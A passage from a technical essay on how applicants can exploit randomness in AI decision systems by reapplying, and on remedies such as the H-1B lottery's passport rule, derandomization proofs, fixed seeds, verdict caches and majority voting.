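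An AI operator who stored a verdict for each application would have to recognise reworded versions of it. The H-1B lottery avoids this problem by tying the draw to a passport, so a worker gets one draw even if the employer, job and salary differ between registrations. The lottery loses nothing by ignoring those differences, because it doesn't consider merit at this stage. The operator of a grant program would want new evidence to count, and so might need to fix a threshold for each person instead of a verdict.

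USCIS also has powers that many operators lack. It already handles passports, because workers need them to enter the country, and it can revoke a petition even after approving it. A company that lets people apply with an email address cannot easily stop someone from opening a second account. Asking for a passport would make a second account harder to open, but it would exclude some honest applicants and give the company sensitive data to protect.

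### People with several real offers

One objection was that an exceptional candidate with several job offers deserves better odds than a weaker candidate with one. The department answered that the lottery does not consider qualifications, and that the number of registrations is a poor measure of talent, partly because some industries and companies have ethics rules against accepting more than one offer at a time. The department acknowledged that some people with multiple offers would lose out, but judged equal chances for everyone more important.

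The objection has some force when the offers are independent. Several employers who each assess a candidate separately provide more information than one employer does, as in Peng and Garg's matching model. But under the old lottery, a registration from an employer who had assessed a candidate carefully counted the same as one from a company that had agreed to help for $10. USCIS could not tell the two registrations apart at that stage without examining the job offers, and registration was meant to avoid examining hundreds of thousands of offers.

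Another commenter argued that the law entitled a worker to a separate chance for each petition, because it requires the government to issue visas in the order petitions are filed. The department replied that a registration is not a petition. It also pointed out that, under the same law, a person with several approved petitions counts only once towards the annual limit.

Repeated tries can still help after the draw. If several employers file petitions for a selected worker, USCIS decides each one, and the worker needs only one approval. An older rule bars related employers from filing several petitions for the same worker without a legitimate business need, and the department kept it to stop them from improving the odds of approval. Unrelated employers can still file separate petitions. The department had also proposed to bar related employers from submitting multiple registrations, but it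 did not adopt that ban because extra registrations no longer help anyone win the draw.

### More entries for higher wages

Two years later, the government stopped giving every worker equal odds. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect for the fiscal 2027 lottery, gives each worker one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the offered salary reaches for that occupation and area. Extra registrations do not add entries, and a selected worker still counts once towards the limit. If each entry had a 25% chance, a worker at the highest wage level would have a 68% chance of selection, the same as four employers' registrations once provided.

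Employers now have a reason to change the details of a job instead of the number of registrations. According to National Law Review's *UPDATE on the H-1B Selection System for FY 2027 Registration Season* (2026), the highest wage level for a mechanical engineer in the Detroit area began at $125,362 in January. An offer of $125,000 would get at most three entries. If each entry had a 25% chance, offering $362 more would raise the chance of selection from 58% to 68%. The government wants employers to offer higher wages, but commenters expected some employers to get the extra entries without paying more, by classifying the job under a lower-paid occupation or placing it in a cheaper region.

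The Department of Homeland Security replied that USCIS would check whether the petition matched the occupation, location and wage level in the registration. If a job is in several places, the employer must use the lowest wage level that applies in any of them. An employer may move a job to a cheaper area if the worker will really work there, but USCIS can deny a later petition to move the worker back if it concludes that the first move was meant to improve the odds of selection. These checks require officials to judge whether a change is genuine, which they did not have to do when every worker had one equal entry.

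Registrations fell again for fiscal 2027, by 38.5% to 211,600, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. Only 17.7% of those selected were in the lowest wage category. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data*, a law-firm commentary, attributes the drop from the peak of more than 780,000 partly to passport-based selection and the higher registration fee. But the new wage weights and a $100,000 payment also applied for the first time that year, and either could have discouraged employers from registering workers at all. National Law Review's *H-1B FY2027 Cap Reached* (2026) says the payment is required for petitions that USCIS cannot approve as a change of status within the country, unless it grants an exception. SHRM notes that USCIS has not yet released complete registration and selection data for the year.

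## Proofs about fixing the draw in advance

Unlike the visa lottery, a grant program needs a rule that does not give repeat applicants another random draw but still accepts an application once new evidence has made it strong enough. Research on derandomization comes close to this by replacing a stochastic decision-maker with a fixed rule that approximates its overall acceptance rates. The proofs apply to any system that assigns each case an acceptance probability, whether or not it is a language model.

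### What a fixed rule can preserve

A stochastic system accepts a case x with probability f(x). A fixed rule always gives the same case the same answer, so it cannot reproduce f(x) = 0.3 on a single case. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) therefore require the rule to match the stochastic system only on rates across many cases, such as the share of all applications it accepts or the share of unqualified applicants it lets through. They want a fixed rule partly because repeated attempts can defeat a stochastic one. For example, if a spam filter stops a message 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to arrive.

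The usual fixed rule accepts a case when f(x) is above one half. Cotter and colleagues prove that this changes any such rate by at most the average of min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}, the probability of the less likely verdict. In the running example, the rule refuses everyone, so the acceptance rate is off by 30 points, the most the bound allows. The change is small when nearly every f(x) is close to 0 or 1. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) still removes randomness by taking the most probable answer, but its random classifier is already nearly deterministic.

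Identical files limit how closely any fixed rule that looks only at the file can match a stochastic system. Suppose 20% of applicants send in the same standard form, for which f = 0.3. The stochastic system would accept 30% of them, but a fixed rule must accept all or none. Accepting none lowers the overall acceptance rate by 6 points (0.2 × 0.3), and accepting all raises it by 14 (0.2 × 0.7). The rule could offset this difference on other applications, but Cotter and colleagues prove that some rate will always be off by at least the smaller figure, here 6 points.

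### A threshold computed from the file

To follow f more closely than the majority verdict does, Cotter and colleagues give different cases different thresholds. They use a hash function, which scrambles its input into a whole number from 1 to k. The same input always produces the same number, while a slightly different input usually produces an unrelated one. The system hashes the file x to get h(x), turns the result into a threshold between 0 and 1, and accepts the file if

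$$f(x) \ge \frac{2h(x) - 1}{2k}$$

With k = 100, a file with f = 0.3 that hashes to 42 has a threshold of 0.415, so the system refuses it. Another file with f = 0.3 that hashes to 17 has a threshold of 0.165, so the system accepts it. Since 30% of the possible thresholds lie below 0.3, the system accepts about 30% of files with this f.

The proof assumes that the operator picks the hash function at random from a pairwise independent family. This means that, for any two different files, every combination of two hash values is equally likely, so one file's threshold carries no information about another's. If there are N different, equally common files with the same f, and k is large, the theorem reduces to a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the acceptance rate is off by less than

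$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{\delta N}}$$

For 1,000 files with f = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, that is 6.5 percentage points, and for 100,000 files it is 0.65. The majority rule would be off by 30 points in both cases.

Cotter and colleagues also compared the rules on six datasets. In one set of tests, the stochastic system picked at random among three to five fixed models. On data about law students and the bar exam, the majority rule changed a performance score (the sum of four true positive rates) by 0.099 on new cases, while the hash changed it by 0.001. The majority rule did poorly on three of the six datasets. No test involved people applying again.

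Under this rule, an identical file gets the same verdict every time it is resent. But Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer could defeat a hashed filter by sending many variants of one message that differ only in their spaces, because each variant has its own threshold. An applicant could do the same with a file. If ten versions all have f = 0.3 and the hash gives them independent thresholds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97.2%, the same as with ten fresh draws. If the thresholds are only pairwise independent, the chance is still at least 81%.

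The operator also has to keep the hash function secret. Otherwise an applicant with a copy of the model could test versions privately and submit only one that passes. The office would receive a single application and have no sign of the earlier tests.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) show in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this rule can treat similar people very differently. They construct sets of nearly identical cases, all with f close to one half, in which any two cases get different verdicts almost half the time. Tossing a separate coin for each case would produce different verdicts about as often. At f = 0.3, two files that differ by one comma get different verdicts 42% of the time.

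### One threshold for everyone

The simplest cure is to draw a single number r between 0 and 1, keep it, and accept every file with f(x) ≥ r. Two files then get different verdicts only if r happens to fall between their acceptance probabilities, so

$$\Pr[\text{different verdicts}] = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Under this rule, files with f = 0.30 and f = 0.31 have a 1% chance of getting different verdicts, compared with about 42% under the hash. An edit that leaves f unchanged cannot change the verdict. Wu and colleagues prove that the rule preserves whatever individual fairness f had, apart from a tiny loss if the computer stores r to a limited number of decimal places.

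The drawback of a shared threshold is that all files with the same f get the same decision. Of 1,000 applications with f = 0.3, the rule accepts all of them with 30% probability and none with 70% probability. The expected number accepted is 300, but because the operator draws r only once, the standard deviation is 458. With the hash, which gives each file its own threshold, the standard deviation is about 14. Under a shared threshold, the minority of reviewers who would have accepted these files either decides every case or has no influence.

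Drawing a new r each month would even out the totals over time, but it would bring resampling back. Someone who submitted the same file with f = 0.3 each month for twelve months would have a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could instead choose r to produce the right total on a typical mix of applications. But r would then be an ordinary cut-off, and a file with f = 0.3 on the wrong side of it would never succeed, whoever sent it.

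A fixed cut-off raises a further problem when applicants can improve their files. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) models people who know the cut-off and improve their files to reach it if it is near enough to be worthwhile. Suppose the cut-off is 0.42 and an improvement of up to 0.10 is worthwhile. Someone at 0.320 improves and succeeds, while someone at 0.319 gives up and fails. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed cut-off leads to one person being accepted and the other rejected in some pairs of nearly identical people. They restore individual fairness by drawing the cut-off at random and limiting how likely it is to land in any narrow range.

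This fairness exists only before the draw. Once people know the number, the same gap appears around it. Zuo and Khalili's prediction procedure also draws a new cut-off each time it runs, so an operator who used it as written would give repeat applicants fresh draws.

### Giving similar files the same threshold

An operator can sort similar files into groups and hash the group, so that all files in a group share a threshold. This is a compromise between a separate threshold for every file and one for everybody. Cotter and colleagues suggest it as partial protection against repeated use, but they note that somebody has to decide which files count as similar and that the overall rates become less accurate as the number of groups falls.

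Cotter and colleagues have another method for systems that randomly pick one of several fixed models. It divides each group in proportion to how often the system would have used each model, and permanently assigns each part to one model. In their tests, this generally matched the original rates more closely than hashing did when both used few groups. A human office could do something similar by returning a resubmitted file to the same reviewer.

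Wu and colleagues form the groups with locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that usually puts similar inputs together. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different two files x and x′ are. A locality-sensitive hash puts them in different groups with probability exactly d(x, x′). A second, pairwise independent hash then gives each group its threshold.

The fairness of this rule follows from two possibilities. With probability 1 − d the files share a threshold and get different verdicts only if it falls between f(x) and f(x′). With probability d their thresholds are unrelated. If f(x) is the smaller of the two, adding up the possibilities gives

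$$\Pr[\text{different verdicts}] \approx |f(x)-f(x')| + 2f(x)\,(1-f(x'))\,d(x,x')$$

with an error of at most 2/k from rounding the thresholds. The shared threshold has only the first term, so the second is the added unfairness. It never exceeds half of d. For two files with f = 0.3 and d = 0.05, it is 2.1%, compared with 42% under the plain hash.

Those are averages over the choice of hash functions, but an operator uses only one choice, so Wu and colleagues also prove a result about a single choice. If the acceptance probabilities of any two files differ by no more than the distance between them, and k = 500, then with at least 75% probability the chosen rule gives matching verdicts to at least 76% of all pairs within a distance of 0.05. The 76% figure is a worst-case guarantee; by their bound on single pairs, the average share of matching verdicts is at least 92%.

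A simple example shows the drawback for the operator. Suppose an application form has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the distance between two forms is the share of answers on which they differ. A hash that reads one randomly chosen answer is locality-sensitive for this distance, but it makes only two groups. Reading more answers makes more groups but also makes an edit more likely to change the threshold. The table assumes 1,000 applicants whose answers are evenly split and unrelated to one another, and who all have f = 0.3 before and after an edit to five answers.

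| Answers the hash reads | Chance that the edit changes the threshold | Chance that the edit turns a refusal into an acceptance | Standard deviation of the number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared threshold) | 0% | 0% | 458 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | 324 |
| 5 | 23% | 6.9% | 82 |
| 10 | 42% | 12.5% | 20 |
| All 100 | 100% | 30% | 14 |

The average number accepted is 300 in every row. To keep the total within about 20 of that, an operator has to allow a refused applicant a 12.5% chance of being accepted after one small edit.

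Persistent applicants can have a higher chance of success than the third column shows. If the hash uses five answers, there are 32 groups, and someone who keeps changing answers could eventually try all 32 thresholds and almost certainly succeed. If it uses one answer, there are only two thresholds to try, so the chance of success is at most 51%. The fairness result applies to a pair of files chosen without regard to the hash, so it doesn't cover a refused applicant who keeps searching until an edit works.

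Wu and colleagues also prove that a fair rule reduces the incentive to alter a file. If acceptance is worth 1 and f is fair enough, a shared threshold leaves no expected profit from any alteration. The locality-sensitive rule leaves a profit of at most half the alteration's cost, plus a rounding term. Both results require the cost of an alteration to match the distance between the two files, and they cover only a single alteration made before the applicant sees a verdict. They therefore don't apply to applicants who edit after a refusal, or who use a program that rewrites an application for five cents, since a complete rewrite then costs no more than a changed comma.

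The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues note that the hash need not use the same information as f. It could use the applicant's household size and the purpose of the grant but not the wording, so that rewording alone would never change the threshold. At the extreme, it could use only the applicant's identity and nothing from the file.

### A secret threshold for each person

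Neither Cotter and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues propose this design. Its properties follow from extending the argument for a shared threshold, but they are not a published theorem.

The operator hashes a secret key together with the applicant's identity and the program's name to get a number r between 0 and 1 that stays fixed for that applicant. The system accepts any file from the applicant with f(x) ≥ r. If r = 0.42, the system refuses a file with f = 0.3 however many times the applicant sends it, and it refuses any rewording that leaves f at 0.3. If adding a missing bank statement raises f to 0.42 or higher, the system accepts the file.

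Suppose a person submits n files with acceptance probabilities f₁ to fₙ. At least one succeeds exactly when the best of them reaches r, and r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So

$$P_n = \max(f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

With a fixed draw, ten submissions at f = 0.3 have a 30% chance of at least one success, compared with 97.2% under fresh draws. Improving the application still raises the chance of success. Someone who applies at 0.3 and then at 0.6 has a 60% chance overall. If the first application fails, the second has a 43% chance, because the refusal means that r is above 0.3.

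This also solves the OR-fairness problem for people who resend the same file, because their chance of at least one acceptance equals f(x) however often they apply. Two applicants with identical files therefore have equal chances even if one applies once and the other ten times. If f is individually fair, the rule is OR-fair.

Among 1,000 people with f = 0.3, about 300 succeed, with a standard deviation of 14, even if all 1,000 submit identical files. The rule uses the applicant's identity as well as the file, so two people with identical files can get different verdicts, and the limit that Cotter and colleagues proved for identical files does not apply.

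| Design | Chance of success in ten tries, same file | Chance of success in ten tries, reworded each time | Chance that two people with identical files get different first verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 97.2% | 97.2% | 42% |
| Threshold from a hash of the file | 30% | 97.2% | 0% |
| One shared threshold | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| One threshold per person | 30% | 30% | 42% |

All figures are for f = 0.3 and rewording that leaves f unchanged. The shared threshold looks best in this table, but it accepts either everyone at f = 0.3 or no one.

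A personal threshold works only as well as the operator's identity check. A person who can pose as three people gets three thresholds and a 66% chance of success with the same file, which is why the H-1B lottery ties each draw to a passport. The operator also has to keep the key secret, because anyone who has it can calculate which identities have low thresholds.

The design also makes bad luck last. One person in twenty has a threshold above 0.95 and needs a file that more than 95% of reviewers would accept. Including the program's name in the hash prevents the same people from being unlucky in every program. The operator could issue new thresholds every year, but then someone with f = 0.3 would have a 66% chance of being accepted at least once in three years.

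Finally, the rule does not stop people from manipulating f. If a model prefers elaborate answers, as most of those in Subramanian's tests did, padding an application may raise f from 0.3 to 0.45, and an applicant with r = 0.42 would then be accepted. Applicants also learn from each refusal that their r is higher than the f of the file just refused. With a personal threshold, they can succeed after a refusal only by raising f, so both honest evidence and tailoring the application to the model's preferences are more valuable than under fresh draws.

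### Finding f

The operator needs a numerical value of f to compare it with a threshold, but many systems return only a verdict. Decision models such as Jev supply the number. With a model that returns only text, the operator has to estimate f by sampling repeatedly and counting the acceptances. At f = 0.3, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.046.

Because of that error, outcomes near each threshold are still random. For a person with r = 0.42 and f = 0.3, a given batch of 100 samples has about a 0.7% chance of containing 42 or more acceptances, which gives about a 7% chance of success over ten applications. With r = 0.35, the chances are 16% and 83%. Averaged over everyone with f = 0.3, the chance of success is still 30% on a single application, but it rises to about 37% with ten applications and 42% with 100. Resampling therefore still helps a little, though far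 less than under fresh draws.

The operator can remove most of that gain by pooling the samples each time an applicant resubmits the same file. After ten applications, the estimate would use 1,000 samples and have a standard error of 0.0145, so reapplying would make the decision more accurate instead of giving the applicant another chance at a lucky result. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report for GPT-6 Luna, 100 runs of a CV cost less than ten cents.

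Fewer samples may be enough to rank cases but not to tell which side of a threshold each one falls on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated the probabilities of a model's next words from its text alone. Estimates from 16 samples had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true probabilities. But at f = 0.3, 16 samples give a standard error of 0.115, so an estimate of 0.42 or more would be common.

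Reading the probability directly from the model narrows the band but does not eliminate it. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated identical prompts on four open models and changed only the other prompts that the processor handled at the same time. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which include the borderline cases a threshold is supposed to settle, varied significantly from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) likewise describes the probabilities from commercial services as fluctuating around an average.

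The verdict can also depend on how the operator reads the model's answer. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured beliefs in two versions of a model, first from the probabilities of two permitted words and then by sampling whole answers and classifying them. In one comparison, the gap between the versions was 33.8 percentage points by the first method and 15.8 by the second. This may be because a model can put much of its probability on words other than the two permitted ones. An operator who switched methods between two applications could therefore reverse a verdict even if the file and the threshold stayed the same.

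An operator who controls how the model picks its words can apply a threshold without reading f at all. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and take the highest total, which selects every token exactly as often as its probability requires. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, draw these random numbers once and reuse them when somebody rewords a prompt. If the only answers are "accept" and "refuse", with random numbers g_a and g_r, a little algebra shows that the model accepts exactly when

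$$f(x) \ge r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g_a - g_r}}$$

and that r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Reusing one person's two numbers thus gives that person a fixed threshold. De Mijolla and colleagues do not discuss applications or derive this special case, but it agrees with their formula for how often two answers match.

The equivalence no longer holds when the model reasons before it answers. Rewording the file can change an early word of the reasoning, which changes every later probability. De Mijolla and colleagues tested longer answers to 300 questions and to reworded versions of those questions. Reusing the random numbers made the answers more alike, but not identical. When they also averaged the model's probabilities over several rewordings, the increase in similarity exceeded 10% in some cases. An applicant could still hope that rewording the file would change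 the reasoning.

All of these methods preserve the model's own f, which may be far from the share of human reviewers who would accept. Like the models' repeated answers to the physicians' dilemmas, token probabilities are usually much more one-sided than human opinion, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In *Depth or Description?* (2026), 94.7% of the probabilities read from one model, Gemma, were below 0.01 or above 0.99. With values like these, two people with r = 0.05 and r = 0.95 would get the same verdict on almost every file, so the personal thresholds would restore hardly any of the disagreement among human reviewers.

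## Engineering tests: seeds, stored verdicts, voting and limits on attempts

A personal threshold requires a dependable value of f, which many operators cannot get from their model. Those operators are more likely to use simpler tools: fixing the random seed, storing the first verdict, taking the majority of several verdicts, or limiting how often people can apply. Engineers have measured how well seeds and voting work on language models. Nobody seems to have published a test of these tools on people who reapply to an AI decision-maker, so their effect on applicants has to be estimated mostly from arithmetic and comparison with related systems.

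### Why the same seed can give another answer

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. Suppose the system accepts an application when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If the seed yields 0.42 and p is 0.3, the application fails every time. But the seed does not fix p. If p moves from 0.300 to 0.301 between runs, the verdict changes for one seed in a thousand. Fu and colleagues conclude that such shifts affect what models write at temperatures above zero.

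The risk grows when the model reasons before answering, because each token of reasoning it draws could come out differently. If each of 500 tokens had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, 39% of answers would differ in at least one token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time, then repeated them amid other traffic. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs diverged almost completely.

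Other traffic matters because, as in the Feynman test, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, two parts of the processor split the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, one part adds all four numbers in order. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer rounds each result to three significant digits, the first method gives 1,010 and the second gives 1,000. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' observation that servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

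Zhao and colleagues had to tie random numbers to each request, because a request might otherwise use a different number if it moved to another place in the batch.

Different hardware also adds numbers in different ways. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven high-precision calculations on three types of Nvidia processor with standard software, and none gave identical results on all three. They also found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of answers diverge. An applicant who resends a file the next day could get a different result for the same reason, even if the operator has fixed the seed.

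Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models that newer ones have since replaced. They ran each model ten times on each of eight tasks, with the temperature set to 0 and the seed fixed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. The task most like an accept-or-refuse decision had 250 questions with two possible answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of them, and Mixtral-8x7B on 84.8%. GPT-4o's full text was identical all ten times on only 46% of the questions, so an applicant could receive the same verdict twice with different reasons. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were repeatable.

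### What repeatability costs

The fixed order of addition that made the Feynman texts identical also slows the model down. Horace He described the method in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at 61.5%, which would lengthen the 26-second speed test mentioned earlier to about 42 seconds. LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a free program for running language models, and reduced the average slowdown to 34%. In 50 trials of each LMSYS test, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommends the new mode mainly for debugging.

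The slowdown can affect everyone on the server. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens a second. When one of them required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and rewrites it from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting. The checks slow only the requests that require repeatability, so an operator could reserve them for verdicts.

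Zhao and colleagues keep the fast methods but make every batch the same size by filling empty places with dummy requests. The table shows how long each approach took relative to normal operation. The tests used different models and machines, so the comparison is rough.

| Approach | Time compared with normal operation |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' original fix | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | 1.3 times |
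| Fixed order of addition, in the test by Gond and colleagues | 2.2 times |
| Fixed order of addition, in the test by Zhao and colleagues | 4.6 times |
| Batches of fixed size, in the same test | 1.7 times |

These costs should not deter a grant program. Ten runs of a CV through GPT-6 Luna cost less than a cent, so even a fourfold increase would be trivial next to a $1,000 grant.

A bigger concern is that the modes don't always work as promised. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. They varied the batch size, the way the program split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. They also compared the model's scores after reading a text with its scores while writing the same text. With Llama 3.1, three of the four configurations matched every time, but with Gemma 3 all four produced mismatches in every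 kind of test. A mismatch means that the raw scores differed, which will often leave the verdict unchanged. Their own program, Vosti, which they support with a computer-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but runs more slowly than the normal modes.

Most of these guarantees end when the hardware or software changes. Zhao and colleagues exclude from theirs new hardware, new versions of the software's core routines, different number formats and different ways of dividing the work among processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reduces the effect of rounding by calculating at higher precision. Cooper and colleagues go further and make the main calculations identical on three types of processor, although their method does not cover every part of the model. Replacing the model changes p for reasons unrelated to rounding,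 and fixing the seed cannot prevent this.

### Which services still offer seeds

Operators who rent a model cannot choose how its server adds numbers. In an older guide, OpenAI promised only a "best effort" to repeat results for the same seed. It also supplied a fingerprint that changes when the company updates its systems, possibly a few times a year. Microsoft warns that outputs can differ even when the seed and fingerprint both match. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older interface marks the setting as deprecated.

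Some services are also removing temperature control. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either the temperature or top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, but not both. The later Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

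Operators who run an open model themselves have more control. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request and derives the random numbers from it, so repeating a request with the same seed produces the same draw even at temperatures above zero. Operators who rent a model can still make the draw with their own random-number generator.

### Who knows the seed

A seed protects against resampling only if applicants cannot choose it. If a form let applicants enter their own seeds, trying ten different ones at p = 0.3 would give the same 97.2% chance of at least one success as ten fresh draws. A fixed but public seed is little better, because applicants with a copy of the model could test different wordings in private. A hashed threshold needs a secret hash function for the same reason.

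Deriving each seed from a secret key and the applicant's identity, as with a personal threshold, avoids this. But secrecy makes it hard to catch a dishonest operator, who could try several keys until a favoured applicant succeeds. As a safeguard, the operator can publish a hash of the key before applications open and the key itself after the round closes, so anyone can check that the two match. The next round then needs a new key, which gives everyone a new draw.

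### How a verdict cache works

A verdict cache stores the first verdict on a case and returns it whenever the same case comes back, instead of running the model again. This makes the model's repeatability much less important.

To recognise a case, the system turns the application into a key, such as a hash of its text. The key should leave out anything irrelevant to the decision, including the date that some templates insert, or the same application would get a new key every day. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests a similar principle for software development, treating two model outputs as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. An operator could treat two applications as the same case if they agree on every fact relevant to eligibility.

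The system then looks up the key. Vosti's cache, which stores intermediate calculations, uses a hash to find possible matches and then compares the exact tokens, because different texts can occasionally share a hash. A verdict cache needs the same check to avoid giving one applicant another's verdict.

If ten copies of a file arrive before the system has stored a verdict on any of them, each may get its own draw. The operator can prevent this by reserving the key when the first copy arrives and making the others wait for its verdict. The system should also save the verdict before showing it, so that nobody can avoid a refusal by closing the page.

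Mandl and colleagues treat a model's result as provisional until it passes a check with criteria set in advance. They allow different runs to produce different acceptable results. That suits computer code, where two different programs can both do the job. But "accept" and "refuse" are both valid verdicts, so the check would not stop an applicant from getting another draw unless the operator also made the first valid verdict final. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, model version and settings, which would help an auditor find out later how the system reached a verdict.

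### Exact matching and matching by meaning

Exact matching almost never confuses two different files but, like a plain hash, it treats a file with one changed comma as new. Ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters catches only the simplest ways of making an old file look new.

To match requests by meaning, a system can use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, then treat texts with similar lists as the same case. This catches many rewordings, but it can also miss important changes. In the refund requests that Yao and colleagues studied, changing the playing time from three hours to 40 minutes made a doubtful claim valid, although almost every other word could stay the same. A system that matched the two requests would return the old refusal despite the new playing time.

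A stricter standard for similarity reduces such mistakes but lets more rewordings through. Let m be the chance that a reworded file escapes the match and gets a fresh draw. If m is the same each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in n attempts at p = 0.3 is

$$P_n = 1 - 0.7\,(1 - 0.3m)^{n-1}$$

With ten attempts, this gives 34% if 2% of rewordings escape, 47% if 10% do, and 84% if half do. Applicants who learn what kind of rewording works will do better than these figures.

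Comparing extracted facts, such as income, household size and documents supplied, would avoid much of the problem. Extraction can also produce errors, particularly if a language model does it, but a person can check a short list of facts more easily than a similarity score. Comparing a new file only with the same person's earlier files also prevents mix-ups between applicants, as long as the operator can tell who is applying.

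### When a stored verdict should change

A stored verdict can become outdated, but every expiry date gives refused applicants another draw, just as issuing new thresholds every year would. Clearing the cache whenever the model changes has the same effect. With three updates in a year, a persistent applicant gets four draws and a 76% chance of approval.

The same problem arises when a rejected applicant submits new evidence. If a document raises p from 0.30 to 0.31, a cache that treats the file as new gives the applicant a 31% chance on the second attempt. If the operator instead stores the random number behind the first verdict and reuses it as that applicant's threshold, the chance is 1.4% (0.01/0.70), which better reflects how little the document added.

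Storing the number also makes model updates less disruptive. If a new model raises p from 0.30 to 0.35, about 7% of those previously refused would now succeed. The operator could store the number permanently and let only the estimate of p expire. However, if an application failed because the system never opened the bank statement, returning the stored verdict would preserve the mistake. Applicants need a way to report such errors that works whether or not the cache detects new evidence.

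### What privacy research found

Privacy researchers have dealt with a similar problem, where someone repeats a question to get past random noise. Suppose a survey asks people a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each person tells the truth half the time and otherwise answers by flipping a coin, so any single answer is wrong 25% of the time. But if people flip again each time the survey repeats the question, someone whose true answer is yes will say yes about 75 times in 100, which reveals their true answer.

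*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. The browser randomises its answer once, stores the result and bases all later reports on it. It also adds fresh noise to each report so that nobody can use the stored answer to track the browser. Averaging many reports removes the fresh noise but reveals only the stored answer, which may be false. The protection weakens if the true answer keeps changing, because the browser randomises each new value separately.

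Diffix, a system for querying databases of personal information, calculated the noise in each answer from the query and the set of people the query matched, so repeating a query returned the same noisy answer. *When the Signal Is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could still learn private facts about individuals by combining the answers to several related queries. Differences between the answers revealed information because the noise depended partly on which people each query matched.

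The comparison with database attacks is limited, because an attacker wants to remove noise, while an applicant hopes for one lucky verdict. But in both settings, if the randomness depends on how a request is worded, people have a reason to reword it. An operator can avoid this by tying the random draw to the applicant instead.

### Majority voting

Asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict makes single decisions more consistent. For an odd number of draws k, the chance of acceptance is

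$$M_k(p) = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

| p | One draw | Majority of nine | Ten attempts, one draw each | Ten attempts, majority of nine each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 65.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9.9% | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 90.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting over several draws rejects nearly all very weak applications, even after ten attempts. It does little when the chance of acceptance on a single draw, p, is 0.3, and nothing when p is 0.5. It also defeats the purpose of a distributionally pluralistic system, which is meant to accept applications at the same rate as a population of reviewers. If 30 of 100 reviewers would accept each of 1,000 applications, a majority vote over nine draws accepts about 99 of them instead of 300. With more draws, the number approaches zero, which is the result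 of always giving the reviewers' majority verdict.

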